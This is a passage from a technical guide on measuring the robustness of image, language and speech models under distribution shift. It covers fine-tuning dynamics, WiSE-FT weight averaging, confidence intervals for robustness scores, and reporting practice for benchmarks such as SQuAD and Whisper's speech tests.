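Pretrained models can rise above the reference line partway through fine-tuning and then fall back towards it. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) in two main sets of experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. In the second, they took larger networks pretrained on Google's JFT images, retrained only the last layer on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

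Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose and fell in much the same way regardless of the learning rate, the loss function, or whether the researchers retrained the whole network or only the last layer. Larger networks generally had higher peaks, as did networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets.

An invented training run shows why the stopping point matters. The expected accuracies come from the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2:

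| ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Expected (%) | Effective robustness | OOD accuracy relative to the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48.5 | 47.1 | +1.4 | −20.5 |
| 70 | 60.0 | 57.2 | **+2.8** | −9.0 |
| 75 | 65.0 | 62.8 | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| 80 | 69.0 | 68.8 | +0.2 | 0 |

Effective robustness is highest when fine-tuning stops at 70%, but the model is then 9 points less accurate on the shifted data than it would be at the end. Any method that slows fine-tuning, such as a lower learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, can therefore seem to preserve robustness if the comparison stops every method after the same number of epochs.

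But the extra robustness partway through is not just a side effect of lower accuracy. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every reference model. The best effectively robust model classified 10% of these correctly (237 images from 198 classes), whereas random guessing would get about two or three right.

The final result also depends on the test set. By the end of fine-tuning, one large network had lost its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why.

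Several attempts to keep the robustness during fine-tuning failed. One attempt mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data so that the model would not forget them. Without these images, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing them in kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not raise effective robustness. Fine-tuning only on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images did raise effective robustness, but ID accuracy was lower.

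### Averaging weights: gains on both measures

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple method that works much better. They fine-tune a zero-shot model such as CLIP as usual, then average each of its weights with the corresponding weight from before fine-tuning:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × zero-shot weight + α × fine-tuned weight

They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The table shows their results for a large version of CLIP, with effective robustness calculated from the same ImageNetV2 line as before. (The two highest ImageNet accuracies are slightly beyond the 83% of the best model used to fit that line.)

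| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | **+5.8** | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | **86.8** | **79.5** | +1.8 | **76.9** |

Here the "model without the change" could be either the zero-shot model or the fine-tuned one, and WiSE-FT improves on both. Its relative robustness, averaged over the five shifted test sets, is +3.5 against the zero-shot model and +8.3 against the fine-tuned one. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is also positive, though 4 points below the zero-shot model's 5.8, while its ImageNet accuracy is 10 points higher than that model's.

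The table also shows that a single shifted test set can be misleading. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points but lowered average accuracy over the five test sets by 4.8 points.

WiSE-FT also improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning on six shifts beyond the ImageNet variants, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points, and ID accuracy was never more than 0.3 points lower.

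### Comparing curves instead of single points

Varying α from 0 to 1 produces a series of models without further training. Plotting their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy gives a curve from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues compared this curve with the models they got by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings. None of these models matched the best part of the curve. Only another form of weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, matched it.

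A single point can be misleading because small changes in settings can have large effects on OOD accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues trained a smaller version of CLIP for 10 epochs with two learning rates, one ten times the other. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. An apparent gain from a new method could easily come from the learning rate its developers happened to use.

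Results published as single points can also leave it unclear whether a training change improved robustness. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists WiSE-FT at 82.5% on ImageNet and 66.6% on average over three shifted test sets, and TPGM at 82.9% and 65.5%. Neither method is better on both, and the numbers don't show whether WiSE-FT with a different α would beat TPGM on both. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an average OOD accuracy only 0.2 points above WiSE-FT's. In the original WiSE-FT experiments, choosing the best α instead of 0.5 raised the average by 0.5 points, so a 0.2-point lead is weak evidence without the curves.

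Comparing all methods at α = 0.5 isn't always fair either. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined its fine-tuning method with weight averaging and found that a middle value of α was not close to the best. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) avoids the problem by plotting the full curves for CLIP models fine-tuned with and without a penalty that favours simpler models. The curve with the penalty is higher over the whole range, which is much better evidence than a lead at one point.

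### Training changes that alter the trend itself

Some training changes move a whole family of models to a different line, or create a line where there was none. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) studied three kinds of change that can put models above the usual line: pruning (removing a large share of a network's weights), data augmentation, and weight averaging with CLIP. For the CIFAR-10 models, they fitted a separate line for each of three architectures because architectures respond differently to pruning.

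Without augmentation, ID accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, with an average slope of −1.11 and an R² of only 0.23. When the training images also had Gaussian noise, the slope was 0.88 and R² was 0.94. An effective robustness score based on the original line would mean little here, so relative robustness is the better measure of the augmentation's effect. The benefit was largest when the altered training images resembled the test images, which is a reason to test on other shifts too.

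Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also looked for a property that would explain which models are robust. For CLIP models tested on ObjectNet, ID accuracy explained only 48% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A second measure, how abruptly predictions change as one image's structure blends into another's, explained 96%. For conventional ImageNet models, ID accuracy explained 97% and the second measure 48%. The poor result for ID accuracy on the CLIP models isn't surprising, because those models came from weight averaging, and their OOD accuracy rises and then falls along each curve. The researchers conclude that no known measure consistently explains robustness best, and they stress that their results are correlations.

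Generative classifiers are a more radical change. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs for each label look like, then picks the label under which the new input is most likely. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* argues that this makes it harder to rely on a shortcut alone, because the model has to account for the whole input. It compares the two approaches on five datasets:

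| Dataset | Discriminative: ID, shifted (%) | Generative: ID, shifted (%) | Relative robustness | Trend of generative classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8, 32.2 | 96.8, 79.4 | +47.2 | Same |
| FMoW | 51.1, 27.5 | 62.8, 35.8 | +8.3 | Same |
| CelebA | 92.4, 50.5 | 91.2, 69.4 | +18.9 | **Better** |
| CivilComments | 90.6, 53.3 | 79.8, 61.4 | +8.1 | **Better** |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2, 78.3 | 98.3, 90.8 | +12.5 | Possibly better, but noisy |

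("Shifted" means the new hospital for Camelyon17 and the worst-performing group for the others, which for FMoW is a region of the world in later years.)

The generative classifiers' largest gain in worst-group accuracy is by far on Waterbirds, where models have to classify birds against misleading backgrounds. But they follow the same trend there as the discriminative classifiers, so the gain is about what we would expect from their higher ID accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers do better on the worst group than discriminative ones with the same ID accuracy.

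Guessing doesn't explain the generative classifier's 61.4% accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments. This needs checking because ID accuracy fell by almost 11 points, and a weaker model can seem robust. If the discriminative model guessed often enough to bring its ID accuracy down to the same 79.8%, its worst-group accuracy would be about 52%, well below the generative classifier's.

However, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The discriminative model in the table has a different architecture from the generative classifier. The generative classifier's architecture, trained as a discriminative model, scored 91.4% on ID data and 35.7% on the worst group. Relative robustness against this baseline is +25.7 instead of +8.1.

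Other parts of the comparison were fairly careful. The researchers trained all the models from scratch and tuned them without using the shifted data. The generative image models were much larger than the ResNet-50 baseline (395 million parameters against 26 million), but larger ResNets did no better.

### A procedure for comparing two training methods

1. Tune both methods equally. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, tries 20 random configurations and repeats the search three times. Equal tuning does not mean averaging over all the settings, as Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, shows. Xia fine-tuned CLIP to recognise pet breeds, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Averaged over four learning rates, LoRA had 71% accuracy on pets against 89% for full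 fine-tuning, mainly because it had barely learned the task at the lowest rate (19%). At each method's best learning rate, LoRA was slightly ahead on pets, with 91.9% against 91.2%. It also kept far more of CLIP's ability to classify unrelated images without further training, with 52% accuracy against 5%.

2. Choose the settings without OOD labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, and they call selection on the test domain an "oracle". *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites their finding that most gains on ColoredMNIST vanish without this help. Held-out data from the training sources are a reasonable default. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tried the more elaborate approach of holding out entire training sources, and found no reliable improvement.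 But ID accuracy can miss large differences in OOD accuracy, as the 8-point example shows. If labelled data from a third source are available, the developer can use them for selection and keep the test set untouched.

3. Compare the methods at equal ID accuracy, or compare their curves. Suppose the new method scores 82% on ID data and 71.5% on OOD data, while two versions of the standard method score 80% and 67.9%, and 84% and 73.0%. Against the weaker version, relative robustness is +3.6. Interpolating between the two gives an OOD accuracy of about 70.4% at 82% ID accuracy, so only about 1.1 points of the gain are due to robustness. For pretrained models, it is best to plot the whole course of fine-tuning for both methods, because they may reach the same ID accuracy at very different times.

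4. Report the ID and OOD accuracy of both models beside every difference. Readers can then check whether the ID accuracies match, calculate relative robustness themselves, and apply a different reference line if they disagree with the one in the report.

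## Putting error bars on scores and combining benchmarks

An effective robustness score of +1 point can easily be noise, because there is error in both the measured OOD accuracy and the expected one:

- **OOD test set.** Another sample of shifted images would give a slightly different OOD accuracy.
- **ID test set.** The same is true of ID accuracy, and its error carries over into the expected OOD accuracy.
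- **Fitted line.** Other reference models would give a different line.
- **Related reference models.** Models with similar designs share quirks, so 50 of them hold less information than 50 unrelated ones.
- **Random seeds.** Training the same model again gives a different score.

### Error from the test images

Taori and colleagues draw a Clopper-Pearson interval around every accuracy. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the true accuracy at which a model would get this many images or more right only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get this many or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. With large test sets and accuracies well away from 0 and 100%, a simpler formula gives nearly the same margin on either side:

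margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of images. For a model with 75% OOD accuracy:

| OOD test set | Images | 95% margin (points) | 99.5% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The error in ID accuracy comes on top. It has to be multiplied by the steepness of the baseline at that point, which for a logit line with slope w is

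β′ = w · β(1 − β) / (x(1 − x))

where x is the ID accuracy and β the expected OOD accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line from earlier, an expected accuracy of 75% corresponds to 84.8% on ImageNet, and β′ is 1.34. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the ID margin is 0.31 points and adds an error of 0.42 points to the expected accuracy. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total margin of 0.95 points.

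Matching the classes increases the ID part of the error because it leaves fewer ID images. For ObjectNet, only 5,650 remain. At the same accuracy and steepness, the ID error would contribute about 1.3 points, more than the error from 10,000 OOD images.

The best published gains on ImageNetV2 were +2.1, +1.5 and +1.1 points, which all exceed the 95% margin of 0.95 points, though the last only barely. On either video test set, gains of 1.1 or 1.5 points would be within the margin. Even if all 204 models in the study lay exactly on the line, about ten would fall outside their 95% margins by chance. Taori and colleagues use 99.5% intervals, which would reduce that number to about one. At that level, the total margin on ImageNetV2 is about 1.4 points, so a gain of 1.1 points is no longer clearly different from zero.

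These margins are somewhat too wide, because all the models are evaluated on the same images. If ImageNetV2 happens to contain too many hard images, the reference line drops along with the tested model's score, and part of the error cancels. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing images at random with replacement, using the same draw for every model, recalculating the score, and repeating thousands of times. For effective robustness, each repetition should also refit the line.

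Ponnock did this for retention, with 10,000 draws of both ID and OOD images. In one comparison, two models retained 0.437 and 0.494 of their accuracy, each with a margin of about 0.013. The margin on the difference would be 0.019 if the two errors were treated as independent, but the paired margin was 0.013, about a third smaller.

Other test sets have the opposite problem, because their examples come in groups. Ten tissue patches from one slide are not ten independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for correlation within each group. The difference can be enormous. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice from language models, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, and a model that gets one variant right usually gets the others right too. With m examples per group and a correlation of r between them, the number of examples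 is effectively divided by

1 + (m − 1) · r

The average correlation was 0.90, so the divisor is about 40 and the benchmark gives only about as much information as 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is more than 7 points, while the top three models were within one point of each other.

### Error from the reference models

Taori and colleagues estimated the error in the line by drawing reference models at random with replacement, fitting a line to the sample, and repeating this 1,000 times. The interval for the expected accuracy is the middle 95% of the resulting predictions.

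This error is small when many models lie close to the line. The 78 standard models typically miss the ImageNetV2 line by about 0.4 points, so the expected accuracy has a margin of only about 0.1 points in the middle of the range, and more towards the ends. This margin covers only the uncertainty in the line itself. Individual standard models fall between 0.9 points below the line and 1.0 points above it, so a model outside the margin is not necessarily unusual.

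The calculation also assumes that the reference models are independent, but the published scores suggest they are not. Five of the six plain EfficientNets are below the line, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Five of the six networks with "squeeze-and-excitation" blocks, which reweight a network's internal channels, are above it, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Language models overlap in a similar way. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that the answers of five models were equivalent to those of about 1.6 independent models.

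Resampling whole families fixes this. Each draw then includes all the EfficientNets once, more than once, or not at all, so the intervals reflect what would happen if the analyst had picked other kinds of network. Suppose 12 reference models miss their line by 2 points on average. The expected accuracy has a margin of about 1.1 points if the misses are independent, but 2.1 points if the models come from three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family.

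With only three families, however, even this bootstrap is unreliable, because there are too few different draws. Leaving out each family in turn and reporting the range of scores is then better.

### Error from the training run

The three ordinary ResNet-50s in Taori and colleagues' collection score −0.77, −0.56 and −0.36 on ImageNetV2. They come from different sources and may differ in more than the random seed, but none was intended to be more robust than the others. CutMix's score of −1.1 is therefore only weak evidence that it makes a ResNet-50 less robust.

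The training seed can change a score more than the choice of test images does. Ponnock compared three models that differed only in seed, when each had reached about 82.5% ID accuracy. Their retention ranged from 43.7% to 48.0%. Ponnock estimates the measurement noise in a single comparison at 0.5 to 1 point, so an interval based only on test images would have missed most of the uncertainty about the training method.

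Three seeds are also very few. The 95% margin of error for the average of three scores is about 2.5 times their standard deviation, because the standard deviation is itself so uncertain. In Ponnock's test of whether more varied attention improves robustness, the margins over three seeds were 2.6 to 7.7 points. Ponnock was looking for effects of one point, and so reports "no detectable response" rather than no effect.

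### What happens near 100%

The simple margin formula shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives 100% ± 0, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 83% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They prefer Wilson intervals, which standard statistics software provides, to Clopper-Pearson intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary.

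Effective robustness is particularly hard to measure when models score close to 100% on the ID test set. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 ID images right. Its true ID accuracy could be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. On the invented line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5, the expected OOD accuracy then ranges from 95.6% to 98.7%. This 3-point range is wider than 2.6 points, the most by which a model with 99% ID accuracy could beat the line. A harder or much larger ID test set helps.

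Ceilings also affect measures that don't use a baseline. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) measures how consistently models answer the same question under 24 different configurations, and finds that consistency rises as benchmarks saturate. Some of this rise is arithmetic, because a model that is 98% accurate under each of two configurations must get at least 96% of the questions right under both. At 60% accuracy, the minimum is 20%.

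### Averaging over several shifts

A model usually has scores on several shifted test sets. One way to combine them is to average the OOD accuracies and fit a single line to the averages. Another is to fit a line for each test set and average the effective robustness scores. The two methods give the same result on untransformed accuracies with the same reference models, but they can rank models differently on the logit scale.

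Here are four invented reference models on an easy shift and a hard one. They lie exactly on a logit line for each shift:

| ID accuracy (%) | Easy shift (%) | Hard shift (%) | Average (%) | Single line fitted to the averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 70 | 56.5 | 3.5 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 80 | 67.9 | 9.7 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| 90 | 81.4 | 35.3 | 58.4 | 57.3 |

The averages do not lie on a logit line, although R² is 0.99 and would not raise suspicion. Now consider two new models:

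| | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| Easy shift (%), effective robustness | 69.9, +2.0 | 81.4, 0 |
| Hard shift (%), effective robustness | 10.7, +1.0 | 35.3, 0 |
| Average of the two scores | **+1.5** | 0 |
| Score from the single line | −0.3 | **+1.1** |

T beats the reference models on both shifts and U beats them on neither, but the single line puts U ahead. Fitting first is therefore safer. The distortion here is only a point or two, too small to explain a result like CLIP's lead of about 31 points on the average of five test sets.

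Averaging the scores afterwards lets the shift with the largest spread dominate. The best models are 29 points above the line on ImageNet-R but about 2 on ImageNetV2, so an average of the two mostly measures how well a model recognises drawings.

Averaging scores across test sets also reduces the error less than it would if the scores were independent, because they all use the same ID accuracy. With four shifted test sets of 10,000 images each, all with the accuracies and steepness of the earlier example, averaging halves the OOD part of the margin from 0.85 to 0.42 points. The ID part stays at 0.42, so the total falls only from 0.95 to 0.6. This margin doesn't cover the choice of shifts, and a fifth test set might give a very different score.

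### Do synthetic shifts predict natural ones?

An average that mixes corrupted images with new photographs makes most sense if both measure the same ability. Taori and colleagues checked this by calculating effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts separately, and correlating the two across the models that were not standard ones:

| Natural shift | Correlation with image corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
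|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions barely predicts robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't predict it at all. Noise probably weakens the first correlation, since most differences on ImageNetV2 are no larger than their margins of error. If half the variation in the ImageNetV2 scores were noise, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of about 0.34, which is still low. The correlation is stronger on the video frames, even though those test sets are smaller, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

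Robustness to individual corruptions correlates better with robustness on ImageNetV2 than the average over corruptions does. For brightness changes, the correlation is 0.56 when measured on the published ImageNet-C files, but only 0.34 when the researchers apply the same change in memory, without the extra image compression. However, training on brightness changes does not seem to help. A ResNet-50 trained that way scores −0.28, close to the best of the ordinary ResNet-50s.

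In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. For each pair, they fitted a line to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, then looked for measures that correlate with the difference between actual and predicted OOD accuracy.

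Accuracy on corrupted images correlated strongly with OOD accuracy but added little information beyond ID accuracy. Adversarial accuracy added little or nothing. The best predictor was accuracy on other natural OOD datasets for the same task, which remained informative after adjusting for ID accuracy. A developer who can add only one test set should therefore collect real shifted data rather than generate corruptions.

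The results also varied greatly between pairs. On some, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. On others, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every model failed on the OOD data, or there was no pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, but Teney and colleagues did, including on Camelyon17. One likely reason is that Wenzel and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with a few preselected settings, while the clearest downward trends came from classifiers trained to be unusual.

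In their averages, ViT-B and ResNet-50 have the same ID error, 12.4%, so the two architectures can be compared without a fitted line. Their OOD errors are 38.4% and 40.6%, each with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the two estimates were independent, the 2.2-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points. Both architectures were evaluated on the same tests, so a paired comparison might show whether the difference is more than noise. It would still not show that the architecture is responsible, because ViT-B had more pretraining data.

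### How recent benchmarks report robustness

Researchers share little common practice for measuring robustness. Stacey and colleagues surveyed work on the robustness of uncertainty probes and found that no two studies used the same combination of OOD datasets. Of the papers, 54% tested only one type of shift, 61% lacked a strong supervised method for comparison, and 46% lacked a strong unsupervised one.

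*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot-control policies on eight tabletop tasks, with changes such as a moved object or a failing camera. It reports success under normal conditions, success for each category of change and the raw drop, but its main tables have no fitted trend and no intervals. The published scores allow a rough fit. For changes made while the robot is working, a logit line through all 17 policies has a slope of 0.47 and an R² of 0.84:

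| Policy | Normal success (%) | Success with changes (%) | Raw drop (points) | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 81.8 | **16.7** | +2.7 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 19.5 | **+9.1** |
| π0-FAST | 80.4 | 55.9 | 24.5 | +5.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 72.2 | 25.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 64.6 | 32.5 | −8.8 |

LingBot-VA has the smallest drop, but π0.5 is much further above the line. π0-FAST and Cosmos Policy have nearly equal drops but are on opposite sides of the line. The line is a shaky baseline because five of the 17 policies are versions of OpenVLA, and R² falls to 0.68 without the two weakest policies, although π0.5 still leads. The developers also used π0.5 to check that every modified task worked, which may have favoured it.

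Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, use two baselines. One is ordinary training, and the other is an "oracle" trained on data from the target domain. Against these they compare eight specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. These are average accuracies for two of the methods:

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | MBCD (%) | MOOSA (%) | Oracle (%) |
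|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kitchen actions from video and sound | 59.8 | **64.9** | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Diagnosing motor faults | 69.9 | 69.1 | **78.2** | 99.9 |
| Classifying sentiment | 65.6 | 62.3 | **66.6** | 75.2 |

MBCD closes almost half of the gap to the oracle on kitchen actions but does worse than ordinary training on the other two tasks. A single average over the three tasks would have hidden this. Dong and colleagues average over repeated training runs but give no intervals in the main tables, so it is unclear whether MOOSA's one-point lead on sentiment is real.

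*CNS-Bench* has an AlexNet-based summary score but recommends reporting accuracy at each severity instead of relying on one number. When it made photographs look gradually more like paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low severity and worse at high severity. Navarro and colleagues instead average over all their shifts, but also publish the separate scores.

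### What to report

1. **The ID test set.** Give its name, size and classes. This is less obvious than it sounds, since *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts ImageNetV2 as in-distribution, while most of the work on effective robustness treats it as shifted.

2. **The reference models.** List them with their ID and OOD accuracies, training data and families, and state whether the model under test was in the fit. Published accuracies are good enough if the test conditions match. For example, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* takes its ordinary classifiers for two extra datasets from an earlier study.

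3. **The scale.** State whether the fit uses logits, probits or untransformed accuracies, and give the slope and intercept so that readers can calculate scores for other models.

4. **The quality of the fit.** Give R², the largest residual and the range of ID accuracies. With few models, R² needs an interval of its own. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.94 between two kinds of test over 11 models, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.99. Among the four proprietary models alone it was 0.21.

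5. **Intervals.** Say what they cover. A good default is a paired bootstrap over test images (or groups of images) that also redraws whole model families and refits the line. Scores for separate training runs should appear next to it, because resampling images cannot reveal how much the seed matters.

6. **Scores for each shift.** Put them before any average, keep synthetic and natural shifts apart, and include the shifts on which the model did badly. If there is an average, explain how it weights the test sets and whether the averaging came before or after the fit.

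## Measuring language, speech and multimodal models

Image classifiers pick a label from a fixed list, so scoring them is simple. Language and speech models write text, and their scores depend on how evaluators compare texts. Many were also trained on so much web data that it is unclear which test sets are in-distribution. Baselines are still useful for these models, but evaluators must choose the score, the scale and the reference models more carefully.

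### Reading comprehension with new passages

In SQuAD, a system reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* introduced four new test sets, drawn from Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, that closely followed the original crowdsourcing procedure. More than 100 systems scored nearly the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones, so repeating the procedure had changed little. Their average F1, which measures the overlap between a system's answer and an accepted one, fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews.

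The researchers also took the tests themselves, after practising on 500 questions. These are some of the results for the Amazon reviews:

| | SQuAD (F1) | Amazon reviews (F1) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

People and XLNet have the same SQuAD score, so comparing them requires no fitted line. People lost only 3.0 points on the reviews, so harder questions can't explain most of XLNet's loss. XLNet-123, a variant of the same model, nearly matches XLNet on SQuAD but scores 4 points higher on the reviews.

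The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. On the New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to an accepted one. Many of its answers probably still contained the right words, with a few missing or extra. Standardising the punctuation did not remove the drop. Reporting both a strict and a lenient score is therefore useful for systems that output text.

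### The trend depends on how a model learned the task

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. They fitted a baseline on the logit scale to fully fine-tuned models, which had adjusted all their weights on SQuAD and had an added layer for marking the answer in the passage. They then looked at where other models fell:

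| How the model learned the task | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, any architecture | On it |
| Fine-tuning only a small number of weights | No noticeable difference |
| Fine-tuning with methods meant to add robustness (RXF, FreeLB) | No noticeable difference |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, marking the answer | Close to it |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, writing the answer | Above it |
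| A few examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights | Well above it |
| No examples at all (zero-shot) | Well above it |

The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Large GPT models also became less robust relative to their SQuAD score as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Image models similarly lose effective robustness during fine-tuning.

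Part of the zero-shot models' lead may come from the scoring. SQuAD is not in-distribution for these models, which never trained on it and so haven't learned how long its answers usually are. Suppose a model lies on the invented line from earlier (slope 0.9, intercept −0.5), with scores of 90% on the ID test and 81.4% on the OOD test. If it answers in full sentences and loses a fifth of its credit on both, its scores fall to 72% and 65.1%. The line predicts 58.7% for a model at 72%, so wordiness alone would give it an effective robustness of about +6 points. People could check for this by judging a sample of answers for correctness, regardless of wording.

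Some of the 15 datasets are also exceptions to the average. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with web search results, most zero-shot and prompted models had no advantage. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improve quickly once they pass about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line would be the wrong baseline.

### Whisper: equal on one test, far apart on others

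Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate can exceed 100% when a system inserts many extra words, so the logit scale is not always usable. It is simpler to find two systems with the same error rate on a reference test and compare them on other tests.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, did this for Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. Its counterpart was a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud. Here are some of the word error rates:

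| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 (%) | Whisper (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| LibriSpeech Other | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 |
| CallHome (telephone calls) | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49.4 |
| AMI SDM1 (meetings, distant microphone) | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| Average of all 13 sets except LibriSpeech Clean | 29.3 | 12.8 | **55.2** |

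Whisper's error rate is less than half of wav2vec's on average, although the two are equal on LibriSpeech Clean. The average includes LibriSpeech Other, a set of more difficult recordings from the same collection, where Whisper has only a small lead. Without that set, the average reduction in error rate is 58.5%. The small lead suggests that wav2vec's main problem is unfamiliar recordings, since it performs fairly well on difficult ones from its own training source.

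As with image models, subtracting error rates can give a different picture from dividing them. Whisper's improvement over wav2vec is larger on the meetings than on Common Voice in percentage points (31 against 21), but smaller as a share of wav2vec's errors.

Both systems have a 2.7% error rate on LibriSpeech, but the dataset is in-distribution only for wav2vec. Whisper never trained on it, so its score is already a result on an unfamiliar source. In 2015, the developers of Deep Speech 2 put human error on LibriSpeech at 5.8% and saw little room for general-purpose systems to improve on clean read speech. The best systems later reached 1.4%, yet LibriSpeech models that matched or beat a person on that dataset made about twice as many errors as the person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues think this is because people take such tests with little or no practice on the particular dataset,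 so their scores, like Whisper's, measure how well they handle unfamiliar data.

The comparison is good evidence that Whisper is the better choice for varied recordings. It is weaker evidence about the training method, because Whisper was trained on roughly 700 times as much transcribed audio as the other system. A fairer comparison would also test both systems on held-out audio from Whisper's own sources, as in the two-test correction for image models.

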